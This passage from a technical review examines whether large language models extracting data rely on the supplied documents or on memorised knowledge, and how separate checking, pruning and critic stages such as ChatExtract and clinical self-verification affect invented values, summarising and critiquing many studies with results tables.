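*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) describes a large experiment of this kind on 250 cancer trials from seven major journals. Windisch was also the lead author of the study on quotes from cancer abstracts. The models had to classify each trial by whether it had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome its investigators had set in advance. Of these trials, 146 had met it, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time.

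The researchers gave each model five versions of the input. The first was the real title and abstract, the second was the title alone, and the third was only the DOI, the string that identifies a paper online. For the fourth, they changed as few words as possible to reverse the reported result, so that a successful trial appeared to have failed or vice versa. The fifth combined this altered text with the real DOI. The correct answer for both altered versions was the reversed result.

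| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed result with real DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The models overwhelmingly followed the text, even when it contradicted the real result. Claude scored 0.01 lower on the altered abstracts than on the real ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored slightly higher, possibly because the alterations stated the outcome plainly, whereas some real abstracts don't make clear which endpoint was primary. Such plain statements make the test easier, and a model that follows them might still rely on memory when an abstract is vague.

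Claude still missed about 8% of the cases in which the altered text reported a success, and 10% when the input included the real DOI, but only 1 to 2% of those in which the text reported a failure. All the missed successes were trials that had really failed, so Claude may have recalled the real results, but it may also be reluctant to call a trial positive.

The high scores from titles alone don't prove that the models remembered the trials, because some titles state the result. The DOI is a cleaner test because it contains almost no information about the outcome, though it can reveal the journal and sometimes the year, and leading journals are somewhat more likely to publish successful trials. Always answering "positive" would score 0.584, and only GPT-5.2's 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.73, lies entirely above that. The intervals for Gemini and Claude run from 0.57 to 0.69, so their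 scores were not clearly better than always answering "positive".

The models replied with a single word and gave no quotes, so the experiment tests whether they used the text, not whether a quote would have identified the part they used. Still, it is the most encouraging evidence on reliance for structured extraction. It used real documents, fairly recent models and a field that a medical reviewer might want to fill.

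### Taking the evidence away

Researchers can also delete the evidence instead of changing it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a document supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell, and which sentences they relied on. They deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" as soon as the evidence is gone.

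The table shows how much of a model's original accuracy remained after one round and after four. Lower figures are better, because there should no longer be any basis for the label. FEVER contains claims about Wikipedia articles, and SciFact contains scientific claims.

| Model | FEVER: after 1 round | FEVER: after 4 rounds | SciFact: after 1 round | SciFact: after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
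| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% | 52% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 1% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models without special training rely more on memory than on the evidence, but the table doesn't support such a strong claim. A document may state a fact several times, so a model can legitimately use another sentence when one is removed. If memory were the main source, the labels should survive all four rounds, but almost none did on SciFact. The stronger evidence for memory is Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, where 32% of the accuracy remained at the end. FEVER's claims are about Wikipedia articles, and a model is likely to have learned such facts in training.

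A more basic problem is that a model might take the answer from the document the first time and fall back on memory only when the sentence is deleted. Its label would stay the same even though it had relied on the sentence when it was there. Deleting a passage tests whether the model needs it to produce the answer. Replacing the fact is a better test of reliance, because the document still gives an answer, but one that differs from what the model remembers.

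The most useful result for extraction concerns ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on FEVER from 83% to 96%, but the model almost stopped reacting to missing evidence. The training examples always contained enough evidence for a definite label, so none of them showed the model when to abstain. A company that fine-tunes a model on completed forms could create the same problem. The model could score well on forms that have an answer for every field but invent values when an answer is missing.

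Their training method, REAL, addresses this by presenting each example twice. One copy includes the evidence, and the model is trained to output the correct label and the supporting sentences. The other omits the evidence, and the model is trained to output "not enough information". Before training, three other models search for supporting sentences that the annotators missed, so that the second copy is less likely to still contain evidence.

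REAL reached 95.7% accuracy on FEVER, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and nearly always withdrew its label when the evidence was removed. This caution came with lower accuracy on unfamiliar material. On climate claims, which it had not seen in training, REAL reached 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, though Deng and colleagues stress that it still beat the untrained Llama. They trained only small open-weight models, and abstaining when evidence is missing doesn't prove that a model uses the evidence when it is present.

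### Can the model's reasoning settle the question?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning that repeats a passage and then derives the value may not show how the model used the document, because the reasoning is also generated text. The model could write a plausible derivation for an answer it was going to give anyway.

*RFEval* (2026) tests this by inserting a passage of reasoning that argues for a different conclusion and letting the model continue. It counts the model's reasoning as faithful if two conditions hold. The reasoning and the answer must take a consistent position, both with and without the insertion, and the insertion must change either the answer or the position of the reasoning that follows. Reasoning that argues for one answer and ends with another fails the first condition, and reasoning that has no effect fails the second.

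The same idea would work for quotes that come before the value. A tester could replace the model's quote with "Fifty-seven patients were randomised" and see whether the value changes.

Researchers disagree about whether such experiments are enough. *Cited but Unused* defines reliance by how the model behaves when the passages change, so it can be measured without access to the model's internals. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal whether the model used a source. It finds the components that influence citations through activation patching, which replaces internal signals in one run of a model with signals from another. Intervening on those components could add missing citations and suppress spurious ones.

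The objection is correct in principle, since an edited document is a different input and the model may process the original differently. But finding the parts of a model that control citations doesn't by itself establish where a particular value came from. It also requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies don't provide for commercial models such as GPT-5.2. A team using such a model can still alter the facts in a sample of its own documents and count how many extracted values change to match.

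## Do separate checking stages remove invented values?

Separate checking stages remove invented values, but the share they remove varies widely between tasks, and they usually remove some true values too. In one experiment with GPT-4, follow-up questions removed more than 90% of false entries, nearly all of them from passages that had nothing to extract. In other experiments, the checks left most of the errors in place. The best-known evidence comes from two methods first released in 2023, ChatExtract and clinical self-verification, so it covers models that are now several generations old.

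### How ChatExtract works

Polak and Morgan (2024), in *Extracting accurate materials data from research papers with conversational language models*, describe a method for collecting measurements from materials-science papers. Each record has three fields: a material, the value of one property, and the unit. ChatExtract doesn't ask for quotes, so its results are about stages alone. It has five steps:

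1. **Sort.** Software splits the papers into sentences and asks the model whether each one gives a value and unit for the property.
2. **Widen.** For each sentence that passes, software adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence, because the material's name is often there.
3. **Separate.** The model says whether the passage contains one value or several.
4. **Extract.** For a single value, software asks for the value, the unit and the material in separate questions, and the model can answer "none" to any of them. For several values, the model fills in a table.
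5. **Question.** Software then asks yes-or-no questions about the entries in the table. The questions suggest that the table may contain mistakes, and they repeat the passage. One "no" is enough to discard the sentence.

All of these questions about a passage are turns in one conversation, so the model can refer to its earlier answers.

For example, a passage might read, "Alloy A has a bulk modulus of 160 GPa and a shear modulus of 60 GPa. Alloy B has a bulk modulus of 145 GPa." Bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists compression. The model might fill in three rows, listing 60 GPa as a second bulk modulus for alloy A. The follow-up question would be whether the passage gives 60 GPa as the bulk modulus of alloy A, with a warning that the entry may be wrong.

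Polak and Morgan think expressing doubt matters because it leads the model to reread the passage instead of repeating its previous answer. They did not compare doubtful questions with neutral ones, so the benefit might come simply from asking again.

### What the follow-up questions removed

Bulk modulus is a demanding test because papers that report it are full of other moduli and pressures in the same units. Polak and Morgan labelled sentences by hand until they had found 100 that contained a bulk modulus, which together held 179 data points. Of the 9,164 sentences they labelled as not containing one, they kept the 1,912 that contained a number.

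An entry was correct only if its value and unit matched the reference exactly and its name identified the same material. The preprint *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models* (2023) adds that any entry from a passage without data counted as false, as did any repeat of a correct entry.

They then repeated the test without the follow-up questions, keeping the other steps. The article reports only percentages, so the counts in the last two columns are approximate, calculated from those percentages and the total of 179.

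| Model | Version | Precision | Recall | True entries | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Full method | 90.8% | 87.7% | 157 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | No follow-up questions | 42.7% | 98.9% | 177 | 238 |
| GPT-3.5 | Full method | 70.1% | 65.4% | 117 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | No follow-up questions | 26.5% | 78.2% | 140 | 388 |
| GPT-3.5 | New conversation for each question | 70.0% | 54.7% | 98 | 42 |

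With GPT-4, the questions removed about 220 false entries and lost 20 true ones, raising F1 from 0.60 to 0.89. With GPT-3.5, they removed about 340 false entries and lost 23 true ones.

Almost all of the reduction in false entries came from passages with no data, where the follow-up questions cut them from 237 to 16. For passages that did contain a bulk modulus, the counts can be derived in the same way from the precision and recall given in the article. In those passages, GPT-4 made one false entry without follow-up questions. Adding the questions removed it, along with 20 true entries. The follow-up questions therefore worked mainly as a second test of whether a passage contained anything to extract. The sorting step was supposed to remove passages without data, but it had let through the ones that produced all 237 false entries.

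Polak and Morgan call these entries hallucinations, which is strictly correct, but many may be real numbers under the wrong heading, such as a shear modulus or a pressure. The article doesn't break them down. In their tests, the model never returned an entry from a sentence without a number, which suggests that it was mostly relabelling numbers it had read.

### How much depends on the empty passages

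The test set had about 19 empty passages for every passage with data. GPT-4 made about 12 false entries per 100 empty passages without follow-up questions and fewer than one with them. If those rates stay constant, readers can calculate precision and F1 for other proportions of empty passages.

| Empty passages per 100 with data | Precision, no follow-up | Precision, follow-up | F1, no follow-up | F1, follow-up |
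|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1,912 (the actual test) | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

On these assumptions, the follow-up questions raise F1 only when empty passages outnumber those with data by more than about 1.9 to 1. The ratio is far higher when searching whole papers for one property, since Polak and Morgan put the usual ratio of irrelevant to relevant sentences at about 100 to 1. It is well below 1.9 to 1 when a reviewer fills in a form from a trial report that covers most of the form's items. The follow-up questions could still be worthwhile there if a false entry does much more damage than a missing one.

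As with quote checks, the questions are less useful when a better model makes fewer false entries. Suppose a newer model made one false entry per 100 empty passages instead of 12, and the questions still rejected the same shares of true and false entries. F1 on the original test set would then be 0.94 without the questions and 0.93 with them. This isn't a forecast, because a newer model would probably also reject fewer true entries.

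Polak and Morgan's results for tables fit this account. They had GPT-4 sort tables by relevance and then extract bulk moduli, but skipped the follow-up questions because a table's layout already shows which value belongs to which material. Sorting reached 95% precision and 98% recall. The extracted data points reached 91% precision and 89% recall, about the same as the full method achieved on text. When sorting is this accurate, few sources without the requested data are left for a later check to catch.

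Polak and Morgan also ran ChatExtract on 684 papers about metallic glasses to collect critical cooling rates, the slowest rates at which a molten alloy still turns to glass. Compared with a hand-made database, precision was 76.9% and recall 63.1%. These rose to 91.9% and 84.2% when the comparison covered only exact values for precisely identified materials. Many of the errors in the larger set were small, such as "0.1" for "<0.1". They did not repeat this run without follow-up questions, so it is evidence for the whole method but not for the checking step.

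### Does the check need to remember the conversation?

Starting a new conversation for each question made GPT-3.5 stricter but not more accurate. By the derived counts, it lost 19 more true entries and made 8 fewer false ones. Precision stayed at 70%, and recall fell from 65.4% to 54.7%. The article contradicts itself on this result, stating in one place that both precision and recall fell significantly and in another that precision hardly changed. The second statement matches the overall figures, although precision fell from 97.3% to 86.6% on passages with several values.

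Polak and Morgan's explanation is that, without the earlier conversation, the model doesn't know how the repeated questions are connected and rejects too many correct entries. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because recall also fell from 88.5% to 76.9% on passages with a single value, and those passages normally skip the follow-up questions. The model may have sent some of them down the wrong branch, or answered the basic extraction questions less well without the context.

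### An independent test with open-weight models

Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, used ChatExtract to extract band gaps from 200 randomly chosen papers. A band gap is an energy that determines how well a material conducts electricity. Only 37 of the papers contained band gap values, 220 in total. The other 163 served as a test of whether a tool would correctly return nothing.

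The team adapted the prompts and used three open-weight models instead of GPT-4. They also ran the same models in a retrieval tool built with LangChain. The tool picks out the most relevant chunks of a paper and extracts data from them, with no follow-up questions. Its two versions ranked the chunks differently, so its results are given as ranges.

| Model | Tool | Precision | Recall | Empty papers correctly left empty |
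|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | ChatExtract | 7% | 13% | 58% |
| | Retrieval | 5–10% | 4–7% | 64–67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ChatExtract | 48% | 11% | 98% |
| | Retrieval | 45–53% | 12–15% | 94–98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ChatExtract | 43% | 20% | 97% |
| | Retrieval | 34–39% | 11–13% | 94–96% |

ChatExtract with Qwen2.5 had the highest F1 of the 12 tool variants in the study, at 27%, and returned entries for only 5 of the 163 empty papers. But the retrieval tool did nearly as well on the empty papers without a checking stage. With the weakest model, ChatExtract returned entries for 42% of the empty papers, more than the retrieval tool did. A model that often invents values may also fail to catch them when checking. The study can't isolate the effect of the follow-up questions, because the two tools differ in too many other ways and Ning and colleagues did not run ChatExtract without the questions.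 With the two better models, ChatExtract took 13 to 16 times as much computing time as the retrieval tool, because it questions the model about one sentence at a time.

The low recall is due more to where the data were than to the checks. Of the 220 values, 82 appeared in tables, which this version of ChatExtract couldn't read, and 70 needed information from more than one sentence (some were in both groups). *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* makes a similar criticism of methods that rely on short clusters of sentences.

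The study also sorted the false entries that the 12 variants made, allowing up to two labels for each. The most common label, used 461 times, was for a number that appeared in the paper but wasn't a band gap. Another 394 labels were for materials that the paper mentioned without giving a band gap. Only 265 were for a material or value that was absent from the paper. This supports the idea that many of ChatExtract's original false entries were numbers taken from the paper and presented as something else.

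### How clinical self-verification works

Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, combined checking with quotes and added a search for missing items. The method makes separate calls to the same model:

1. **Original extraction.** The model lists the items, such as a patient's diagnoses.
2. **Omission.** The model looks for items that the list has missed. For long documents, this step runs at least five times and continues until it finds nothing new.
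3. **Evidence.** The model finds a passage in the document for each item.
4. **Prune.** The model uses those passages to delete items that are wrong.

In the article's example, the original extraction finds only hypertension. The omission step correctly adds a mass on the right adrenal gland but wrongly adds liver fibrosis. The quote for liver fibrosis shows that the doctors had ruled it out, so the last step deletes it. The order of the steps matters because searching for missing items can introduce false ones.

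Gero and colleagues tested the method on lists of treatment groups in 100 trial abstracts, medication names in 105 snippets of clinical notes, and diagnosis and procedure codes for three sets of 250 hospital records. They used ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (the older text-davinci-003) and averaged the results of three runs. The ranges below cover the three models, and the mean gains are calculated from the article's table.

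| Task | F1, plain extraction | F1, self-verification | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment groups | 0.342–0.512 | 0.456–0.575 | 0.096 |
| Medication names | 0.884–0.929 | 0.898–0.935 | 0.013 |
| MIMIC-III records, ICD-9 codes | 0.431–0.652 | 0.435–0.678 | 0.019 |
| MIMIC-IV records, ICD-9 codes | 0.691–0.718 | 0.702–0.755 | 0.023 |
| MIMIC-IV records, ICD-10 codes | 0.434–0.487 | 0.442–0.533 | 0.023 |

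F1 rose in all 15 combinations of model and task, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the gains were small, and five of the nine gains on codes were smaller than the article's standard error for plain extraction.

Scores for treatment groups improved the most, but part of that gain may come from changes in wording. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, ignoring capitalisation. Gero and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises acronyms and alternative names, but they expect it to affect all methods equally. If the later steps moved the model's wording closer to the abstract's, however, the method that used them would be penalised less.

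### What each clinical step contributed

Gero and colleagues also ran some of the steps without the others, using the best model for each of two tasks.

| Steps | Medication names: precision | Recall | F1 | ICD-10 codes: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original extraction | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.544 | 0.448 | 0.487 |
| With omission | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.501 | 0.517 |
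| With pruning | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.557 | 0.451 | 0.504 |
| All steps | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.558 | 0.498 | 0.533 |

The omission step raised recall and pruning raised precision on both tasks. As a rough illustration, if the notes contained 1,000 medications and the averages were treated as totals, plain extraction would find 928 and add 71 false ones. Looking for omissions would find 18 more but add about 57 false ones, so F1 would fall. Pruning the original list would remove about 22 false entries and 12 true ones. All the steps together would leave 928 true entries and about 57 false ones, which is about a fifth fewer false entries than plain extraction with no net loss of true ones. This is a modest result compared with ChatExtract's. The snippets were short and usually contained medications, so the model had fewer chances to invent a medication where there was none.

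Pruning barely raised precision on the diagnosis codes, and more of the improvement came from finding missed diagnoses in long records. Pruning could not fix some of the remaining errors because the model extracted diagnoses in words and converted them to codes at the end. A correct diagnosis with good evidence could therefore still become a wrong code.

In the article's experiment, pruning always used the passages quoted in the evidence step, so the results can't show whether the quotes helped or whether a second look at the list would have done as well. The quotes did tend to come from relevant parts of the text. For treatment groups, 93% of GPT-4's passages overlapped with text that human annotators had marked as describing a treatment, compared with 84% for GPT-3.5. But a passage can overlap with the marked text without supporting the extracted value.

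Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The article gives an average gain of 0.056, but the 15 results in its table average about 0.035. It mentions a gain of more than 0.3 for GPT-4 on medication status (whether a patient is still taking a drug), and according to a caption, evidence improved F1 on that task, but the tables contain no results for it. Three missing results totalling about 0.49 would explain the higher average, which is plausible if GPT-4 alone gained more than 0.3. In that case, the method's largest benefit would come from results that readers can't inspect. The standard error for GPT-4's plain extraction of ICD-10 codes is also 0.02 in one table and 0.002 in another, so the uncertainty about the smaller gains is unclear.

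### Separate calls or one long prompt?

A user could save money by putting all the instructions in one prompt. Gero and colleagues tried this on two tasks, telling the model to look for missed items, find evidence and verify each item before giving its final answer.

| Task | Model | Plain extraction | All steps in one prompt | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment groups | ChatGPT | 0.342 | 0.316 | 0.456 |
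| | GPT-4 | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.530 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.512 | 0.436 | 0.575 |
| Medication names | ChatGPT | 0.892 | 0.758 | 0.898 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.884 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.935 |

The long prompt did worse than plain extraction in five of the six cases and about the same in the other. ChatGPT's F1 on medication names fell by 0.134, although the article calls the results slightly worse. At least with these models, asking a model to check its work is not the same as running a separate check.

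The reason is less clear because the article gives only F1 for the long prompt, which doesn't show whether the model missed more items or added more false ones. The model might also have mixed quotes and comments into the final list, which exact matching would count as errors. Many current models reason at length before answering, but none of the three tested did, so a current model might follow the long prompt much better.

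*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) isolates the effect of separate calls more cleanly, although its task was judging whether AI agents had done what users asked, not extracting data. A model that judged in one step was right 65% of the time. Telling it to write down its general expectations first, within the same prompt, raised this to only 66%. Moving that step to a separate call with the prompts unchanged raised accuracy to 74%, and giving the step a dedicated prompt raised it to 76%. The article's explanation is that a model that can already see the agent's work writes expectations that fit it. With separate calls, the model caught many more failures but approved fewer genuine successes (84%, down from 90%). ChatExtract's follow-up questions involved a similar trade-off.

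*Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (Luo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is the one counterexample, and a weak one. It included a self-check in a single prompt that asked Llama-2-13B to find when a patient's main symptom began. On a test set of 85 notes, F1 was 0.94 with the self-check and either 0.769 (according to the article's table) or 0.86 (according to its text) without it. The prompt also spelled out reasoning steps modelled on a doctor's, which may have given the self-check something specific to review. The test covered one field and one old model, so it shows only that a check inside a single prompt can sometimes help.

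Separate calls can still share information. In clinical self-verification, each step receives the results of the previous ones, and ChatExtract did worse when its questions lost their shared history. The two experiments suggest giving the model one job at a time, along with the information that job requires. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, found that a single direct prompt outscored a two-stage workflow on all six models they tested, but that workflow had no checking stage. It only labelled the relevant text and then extracted from it.

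### Checking stages in 2026

Recent work shows a smaller benefit. *MEvince* (2026) identifies attack techniques in malware reports and compares the entries before and after a separate verification step. The evidence and the language model's answers were identical, so any difference comes from the check. It removed 25 false entries and 3 true ones, a slightly less favourable ratio than the 11 to 1 that ChatExtract achieved with GPT-4. For example, the verifier rejected an entry saying that attackers sent stolen data out over an unusual protocol, when the cited statement mentioned the theft but no protocol. Most of the false entries passed the check, however, so average precision rose only from 0.366 to 0.384, and F1 from 0.306 to 0.310.

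In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) used one model to extract experiments on the chemical recycling of plastic and another to audit them. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 3,942 records from 561 papers. GPT-OSS-120B then compared each record with the full paper, field by field, and proposed corrections with citations. It accepted 67.5% of the records as written. Its corrections mostly concerned quantities, where the first model had often combined numbers from related experiments, an error that a verbatim match would miss.

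The auditor agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of 112 records. The team included every record on which the auditor and a simpler string-matching method disagreed, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole dataset. Some of the roughly 1,280 records that the auditor rejected were probably correct. The published data include both the original records and the proposed corrections, and the abstract gives no error rate for the corrected records.

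Unlike the clinical study, the same project also tested evidence requirements separately from the audit. When the extraction prompt required the model to list the labels of the paragraphs and tables behind each record, F1 rose from about 0.716 to 0.780, averaged over three runs. This gain came before the second model had checked anything, though the labels are not word-for-word quotes and each list covers a whole record instead of one value.

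## Which ways of dividing the work help, and which do not?

Dividing the work helps most when a later stage gives the model a narrower question than the first, or information the first lacked. Telling a model to think step by step or review its own answer usually changes little and sometimes makes the result worse. The evidence is uneven, partly because some researchers tuned their prompts on the data they used for scoring.

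### Asking the same model to think again

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested two simple instructions on 36 papers used for a Japanese sepsis guideline. The first, *chain-of-thought prompting*, added "Let's think step by step" before the ordinary prompt. The second, *self-reflection*, was a follow-up instruction to find problems in the model's answer and improve it.

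The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. In each of three sessions, they filled in 504 cells of background information, such as study design, and 208 cells of outcome data, such as the number of deaths in each group. The background columns below show the share of error-free cells, averaged over the sessions. The outcome columns show the number of cells with an error in the first session.

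| Model | Background: ordinary | Step by step | Self-reflection | Outcome errors: ordinary | Step by step | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.2% | 85.0% | 77 | 80 | 91 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 31 | 38 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 143 | 136 | 80 |

Neither instruction changed accuracy on background data by more than 3.4 points. On outcome data, the ordinary prompt got 64.4% of cells right with GPT-4o, 80.7% with Claude and 27.8% with Gemini, averaged over the sessions. Self-reflection raised Gemini's figure to 63.0%, mainly because Gemini had left most of the cells empty and the second turn gave it another chance to fill them. In the first session, self-reflection added 15 missing values for both GPT-4o and Claude. Some of that increase may be chance, since GPT-4o's outcome answers agreed across sessions only 45%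 of the time.

There were few invented values to remove. In the first session, reviewers found at most five fabricated outcome cells for any model and prompt. The exception was Gemini's background data, where fabrications fell from 11 to 4 with step-by-step prompting and to 1 with self-reflection. Self-reflection made each paper take 1.7 to 2.7 times as long to process.

Step-by-step reasoning has worked poorly across a range of clinical text tasks. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks and found that 86.3% of the models did worse with it, with the weaker models declining most. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports a significant improvement, particularly for fields that require logic or calculation.

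The quality of the instructions may explain part of this disagreement. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes. Their reasoning prompt listed four steps: find the relevant text, compare it with the definition, judge how strong the evidence is, and choose a score. Adding these steps raised agreement with human scores from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.60 when the researchers had first refined the instructions on 12 other interviews, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 when the instructions were unrefined. Taking a majority vote over ten runs required ten times as many calls and raised kappa by only 0.04 for the refined prompt without reasoning and 0.01 for the refined prompt with it.

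Luo and colleagues raised F1 to 0.94 by adding a self-check within a single prompt. They added it because the model often reasoned correctly but then gave a final answer that did not follow from its reasoning. The article's text reports an F1 of 0.86 without the check, but its table gives a different score, probably because two rows are swapped. If so, the table's score is 0.84, close to the one in the text.

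Either way, the gain is small in absolute terms. Only 63 of the 85 samples contained an onset, so a gain of 0.08 to 0.10 in F1 is about five or six answers. Luo and colleagues refined the prompt over many rounds and don't describe a separate set of notes for this, so the score may partly reflect tuning.

### A critic that knows which errors to look for

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, found that a second call to the model helped much more when the prompt described the errors that tend to occur. They used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source projects, discussed whether projects were doing well. One label was for emails that assessed how a project's mentors had helped it.

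One researcher then read 60 emails per label that GPT-4o had marked as positive, and found that 8% to 53% of the markings were wrong, depending on the label. Some did not fit the label's definition, as when the email's author merely mentioned being a mentor. In others, GPT-4o had mistaken a debate about a criterion for an assessment of the project. The team described both kinds of error in a new prompt and used it in a separate call to the same model to check each positive marking. This critic received the email, the definition and the first call's reason, and could only confirm or veto the marking.

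The team used the critic on the four labels with the most errors. In the table, the counts come from the percentages in the article, and F1 is for the whole pipeline.

| Label | Wrong markings among 60 | Wrong markings vetoed | Valid markings vetoed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 28 | 21 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
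| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The critic vetoed 67 of 88 wrong markings and 12 of 152 valid ones. These figures are probably too favourable, because the team tested the critic on the same markings it had studied before writing the critic's instructions. The F1 scores draw on 150 new emails, but only about six or seven emails qualified for each of the two weakest labels, so the team combined these with the 60 markings per label it had already studied to get a steadier estimate.

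The comparison also favours the critic because only the critic was given the stricter rule used in the final scoring. The team decided after the first stage had run that debates about a criterion should not count. Part of the gain might therefore come from better instructions. The team could have put these in the original prompt at no extra cost per email, but they did not test that.

A checking stage can also be more effective when it has information that the earlier stages lack. *CTI2TTP* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds attack techniques in security reports. Its verifier compares each candidate with the definition in MITRE's catalogue of techniques. Removing the verifier lowered precision by 26.6 points, a far larger effect than the check on malware reports had in *MEvince*. Recall also fell, by 16.1 points. The verifier can improve recall because it helps the system choose between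 similar techniques, whereas a filter that only deletes entries cannot. Removing the pipeline's first stage, which breaks a report into the attackers' individual actions, mostly affected recall, which fell from 95.5% to 76.3%, while precision fell by 4.9 points.

### Second passes, pruning and smaller pieces

Causal Map's *Coding texts with LLMs* covers a wider range of designs than any of these studies. Causal Map sells software that extracts causal claims from interviews, such as "the training improved my confidence", each with a verbatim quote. In July 2026 the company ran about 34 experiments with 22 versions of its prompt and nine models, mostly from the Gemini and Claude families. The results appear in working notes that give few of the counts behind their percentages, but the company does openly report noise. Four identical runs found 4, 1, 0 and 0 items of the kind the team was tuning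 for, so a week of comparisons between single runs could not distinguish real differences from noise.

A second pass helped when it had a separate task. The team wanted the model to record failed influences, such as "we ran the campaign but nothing changed". Four rounds of rewording the main prompt made no difference. A separate pass that looked only for such claims found nearly all of them and returned nothing from a text that had none.

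When a second pass simply asked the model to find what it had missed, it returned one to three items. When the prompt required it to find a link for every unconnected item in its output or write "none", it returned 15. The company then applied the same idea to the first pass. It numbered the paragraphs and required at least two claims from each one, or "none" with a quote of the most causal-sounding phrase and a reason for rejecting it. The quote here supports an abstention rather than an extracted value. This change raised recall by 20 to 40% at moderate text lengths, but stopped working beyond about 32,000 characters, when the model began to write "none" without processing the text properly.

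Pruning worked best when a different model did it. A cheap model produced too many items, and a more careful one removed about 70% of the wrong items while keeping about 95% of the good ones. The original model left twice as many errors when it pruned its own output. Causal Map measured a 17% error rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the high-recall model in its tests. Out of 100 items with that error rate, a different model would leave about 79 good and 5 wrong, while the same model would leave about 10 wrong.

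Reversing the order of the two models failed. The cheap model made a rough list of candidates, and the strong model wrote the final items with that list in view. The strong model relied too heavily on the list instead of reading the text afresh, and it used four times as much hidden reasoning. This is probably because deleting a finished item takes one yes-or-no decision, while writing from another model's list means reconsidering everything on it.

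The amount of text per call mattered more than any change to the prompt. Pieces of 2,000 characters produced 50% more good items than pieces of 4,000. The model returned 6 items when it read a document of 89,000 characters whole, and 114 when it read the same document in pieces. But a model reading small pieces can't connect a cause on one page with an effect on another. A pass over the full text found many of these missing links but invented others, so the company's code accepts an added link only if its quote matches the source.

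The company's default was still a single pass with Gemini 3.5 Flash over 2,000-character pieces, but the company was moving towards larger pieces with paragraph-by-paragraph accounting, followed by a pass to find missing links.

### Splitting the form

A pipeline can also divide the fields between calls, or ask for values and evidence separately. Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026) tried both in *RegExtract*, using GPT-4o on 20 US state documents about PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. When the model gave each value and its source passage in sequence instead of together, it identified the right regulations more often (F1 of 0.94 against 0.88), but the details it extracted for those regulations scored lower (0.67 against 0.71). The documents contained only 46 regulations, so the 0.06 difference in F1 amounts to about three of them.

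Asking for the document-level fields one at a time had no clear overall benefit, although it helped with a few fields, such as the regulation's legal status. Most fields needed more context than a single question supplied. Including worked examples in the prompt improved the accuracy of the values more than any division of the work did.

*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) compared six strategies on 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity bills, including one that asked for a single field per call. Examples again worked best. The strategy that gave the model examples of completed bills reached an F1 of 97.61% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than 19 points above a prompt without examples.

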